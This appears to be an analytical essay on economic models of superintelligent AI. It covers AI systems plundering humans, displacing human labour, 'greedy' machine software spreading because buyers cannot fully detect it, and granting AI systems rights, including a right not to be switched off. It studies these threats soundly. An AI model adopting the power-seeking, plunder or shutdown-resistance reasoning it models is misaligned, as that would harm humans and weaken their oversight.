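The third restraint applies to a superintelligence that expects only one chance to steal. Because it would take any large stock of zinc, people produce only what they need. Thompson borrows this idea from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The superintelligence can then steal the little that people have, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose that ignoring them and working on something else is worth 40 to it, and that the trade will bring it 50 on delivery. It pays in advance if it values a gain at delivery at 80 percent or more of the same gain today. People deliver because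 it would otherwise come back and take what little they have.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if the superintelligence cares little about the future and humans can neither punish it nor leave.

### What humans must have to offer

That list needs a fourth condition, which is that the ruler depends on people's labor. In the example, plunder left the ruler with 20 a year because it needed people to produce the zinc. Suppose it could instead remove the people and work the mines with machines that bring in 50 a year. The formula then gives (100 − 40)/(100 − 50), or 1.2, and a discount factor cannot be above 1, so plunder is better however patient the ruler is. At a d of 0.9, plunder is worth 550 and restraint is worth 400. Patience now works against humans, because a more patient ruler gives more weight to the future income from its machines.

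Thompson argues in a footnote that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. All three of his restraints depend on this claim. The third also assumes that the superintelligence can take goods but cannot force people to work, which seems an odd limit on a system that no government can stop. Thompson then considers a system that needs nothing from humans but harms them by accident, perhaps through pollution, and suggests that they might pay it to stop. Since it needs nothing from them, they would have great difficulty finding anything to pay it with.

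Rivals can also make a ruler less patient. Suppose the ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 has a one in five chance each year of losing its territory to another system. Next year's income is then worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times as much as this year's. That is below the 0.75 threshold, so the ruler plunders now. Competition between superintelligences gives people somewhere to flee, but also gives each ruler a reason to plunder sooner.

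When rival European powers conquered Africa, they restrained one another without protecting Africans. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present. They drew many of the borders later, in treaties with one another, and mostly avoided fighting one another over the land. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

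Africans did have something to offer, since the colonizers wanted their labor. Thompson's first restraint worked to some extent. Many people left the French colonies of Ivory Coast and Upper Volta for the British Gold Coast to escape taxes and forced labor. But in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private possession, the second restraint failed badly. His agents took hostages and killed people to make villages gather wild rubber, and a great many Congolese died. Leopold had reason to hurry, because rubber plantations elsewhere were about to bring down the price.

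An international campaign forced Leopold II to give up the Congo in 1908, and many of the campaigners acted out of concern for the Congolese. Thompson's superintelligences would have no such concern, so in this respect the history is more encouraging than his model.

### Work that pays less than it costs to live

The claim that humans would still be worth hiring comes from the theory of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI system can copy itself, so it doesn't run out of time as a lawyer does. Salib and Goldstein, drawing on the economist Noah Smith, expect it to run short of computer chips or electricity instead.

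Suppose a machine full of chips earns an AI system $100 an hour by doing research. In the same hour, it could direct robots to do ten repairs, while a person could do one. The machine is better at everything, but each repair it does costs the AI system $10 in lost research income. The AI system therefore gains by hiring people to do repairs at any wage below $10 an hour, or $80 for an eight-hour day.

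The person also has to eat, and growing food takes land. Suppose the plot that feeds one person could, if covered in solar panels, power the machine for four hours a day. How much AI systems will pay for the plot depends on how much of the machine's $100 an hour goes to the electricity supplier, and this share is larger when electricity is scarce.

| | Chips are scarce | Electricity is scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
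| Electricity's share of the $100 | $5 | $95 |
| Most that AI systems will pay for the plot per day | $20 | $380 |
| Highest wage per day | $80 | $80 |
| Other living costs per day | $20 | $20 |
| What the person has left | $40 | −$320 |

Hiring the person is worth the same to the AI system in both cases. But when electricity is scarce, the person cannot afford the land that grows the food, even though nobody has broken a law or stolen anything. In this example, people can live on their wages only if electricity's share is $15 or less.

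Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the wage is enough to live on. Horses had a similar problem. They could still pull a plow as well as before, but tractors did the work for less than it cost to feed a horse. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the problem and say that an AI system short of energy would be inclined to "let humans starve in the dark". They expect a very capable system to solve the shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, and then to be limited by chips again. That might happen for a time, but a system that always bought more of whatever it lacked would tend to make chips and electricity scarce together, and people in the example cannot survive even an equal split.

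Progress in AI can raise or lower wages. If the machine earned $1,000 an hour from research, a repair would be worth $100 and wages could rise. If it could do 100 repairs an hour instead of ten, the highest wage would fall to $1 an hour, too little to live on even where land is cheap.

Ownership matters more than wages when land is expensive. A person who owns one plot can eat what it grows, and someone who owns several can rent out the others for $380 a day each and become rich. Humans own nearly all the land today, so people with little property would be in the most danger, at least while AI systems respected property rights.

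### Selection among AI systems

Thompson's superintelligence decides what to take. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) describe a market in which people could lose everything without any machine deciding to take it.

In their model, firms use machines to make consumer goods and more machines. Software in each machine determines how much of the machine's output goes into new machines, and every new machine carries a copy of that software. Humans own the firms and the electricity, and firms choose how much electricity each machine gets.

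Suppose each machine makes 1.5 units of output, and efficient software uses one unit to replace the machine and 0.5 for consumer goods. Then a copying error produces software that makes 1.01 machines instead of one. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of machines running the faulty version falls to zero, firms gain nothing by producing more of them, and they stay rare. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones multiply. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each machine gets less and less of it, until it can produce only its own replacement and no consumer goods.

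Ely and Szentes think the realistic case is in between. Suppose buyers can count how many machines each machine made, but with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. An efficient machine may then seem to have made 1.1, so buyers can identify a greedy machine only if they count more than that. If errors near the maximum are very rare, software that makes 1.01 machines might be detected one time in 200. Even if firms scrapped all the new machines in each detected case, the number of machines running it would grow by about 0.5 percent per generation, or more than a hundredfold in a thousand generations. Software that made 1.05 machines might be detected one time in eight, and would die out.

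Software can therefore spread if it is only slightly greedy, but not if its greed is obvious. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers can observe the software perfectly, the only stable outcome is one in which no consumer goods are produced, however small the buyers' errors are.

The proof depends on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, software that made 1.01 machines would be detected one time in 20 and would therefore shrink by about 4 percent per generation. The model also has no regulators, and people in it sell all their electricity even when the price is zero. In reality they would surely keep some of it, much as Thompson's zinc producers hold back.

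The theorem is therefore a poor forecast, but it identifies a weakness in competition. Buyers can punish only behavior they can detect, and rivals that keep slightly more for their own growth will slowly displace those that keep less. This selection would work against a system that spared people out of kindness and grew more slowly as a result, but it would not remove Thompson's patient tax collector, which spares people because it profits from them.

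Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no system ever rebelled. The losses could reinforce one another, since people who earn less tend to have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

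This is Thompson's second restraint applied to human governments. A government that depends on taxing wages needs productive citizens, but one that could live on taxes from data centers would need them much less. Although democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, pensioners vote, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. People would keep their votes in an automated economy, but it is unclear whether governments would go on respecting those votes once they no longer needed the voters for anything else.

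### Giving AI systems contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems contract and property rights so that trade with humans is more attractive than conflict. In their prisoner's dilemma, humans and AI systems each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. The two sides could promise not to attack, but if one broke the promise and won, no court would be left to punish it.

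A legal right not to be switched off would not reliably solve the problem either, because humans would lose whatever AI systems gained from it. If humans can gain 5,000 from AI systems that don't resist, they could give up 1,500 and both sides would prefer peace. But if they can gain only 3,999, no transfer works, because AI systems need more than 1,000 to stay peaceful and humans need to keep more than 3,000.

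Small contracts are different because courts can enforce them and both sides gain. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 deals are worth more than the 5,000 gained from a surprise attack. AI systems would need property rights to keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them.

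Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. This is a mistake, because with discounting even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor between one deal and the next. That is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With a deal every day, that only requires valuing next year at about 80 percent of this year. With one deal a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough. The proposal therefore needs trade to be frequent or very valuable.

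Even then, each side will trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000 to an AI system, it does better by trading when the chance that humans will trade is more than one in six. If trade is worth only 5,100, the system has to be more than 90 percent sure that humans will trade. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself show that humans intended to cooperate.

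They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade in an experiment were more likely to vote for peace. These groups needed one another, and neither could do everything the other did at lower cost. The evidence is therefore more relevant to the early stages of AI than to a superintelligence.

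One objection is that AI systems would use their wealth to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. War would then be worth 40 percent of the resources to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 percent. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, war would be worth 76 percent to it and 4 percent to humans. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful divisions to war, but humans could count on little more than 4 percent.

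Humans who expected AI systems to become stronger than them might prefer to fight while the odds were still even. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade makes everyone richer, which could in principle make up for humans' smaller share of the economy, because 4 percent of an economy ten times as large equals 40 percent of today's. To slow the change in power, they would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and would punish them severely for trying to gain power. They think that if AI systems were already overwhelmingly strong, humans would be "dead either way," whether or not the systems had rights.

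Other objections are more practical. The AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers whether companies could profitably build AI systems that had rights and what would count as a single AI system. A company whose system kept its own earnings would recover less of what it had spent on training, so it would have a reason to oppose a law granting those rights. Fines would also deter a system less if it could transfer its money to a copy of itself before the court reached a verdict.

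Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AI systems as one player, but several systems might behave differently. Those that traded with humans would lose business if another system attacked their customers, so they would have a reason to defend those customers. In the example with the machine and the plot, a worker saves AI systems at most $80 of machine time a day. When chips are scarce, the worker's land is worth only $20 a day to them, so protecting the worker can be profitable. When electricity is scarce, the land is worth $380 a day, and the systems would gain more by dividing the land among themselves.
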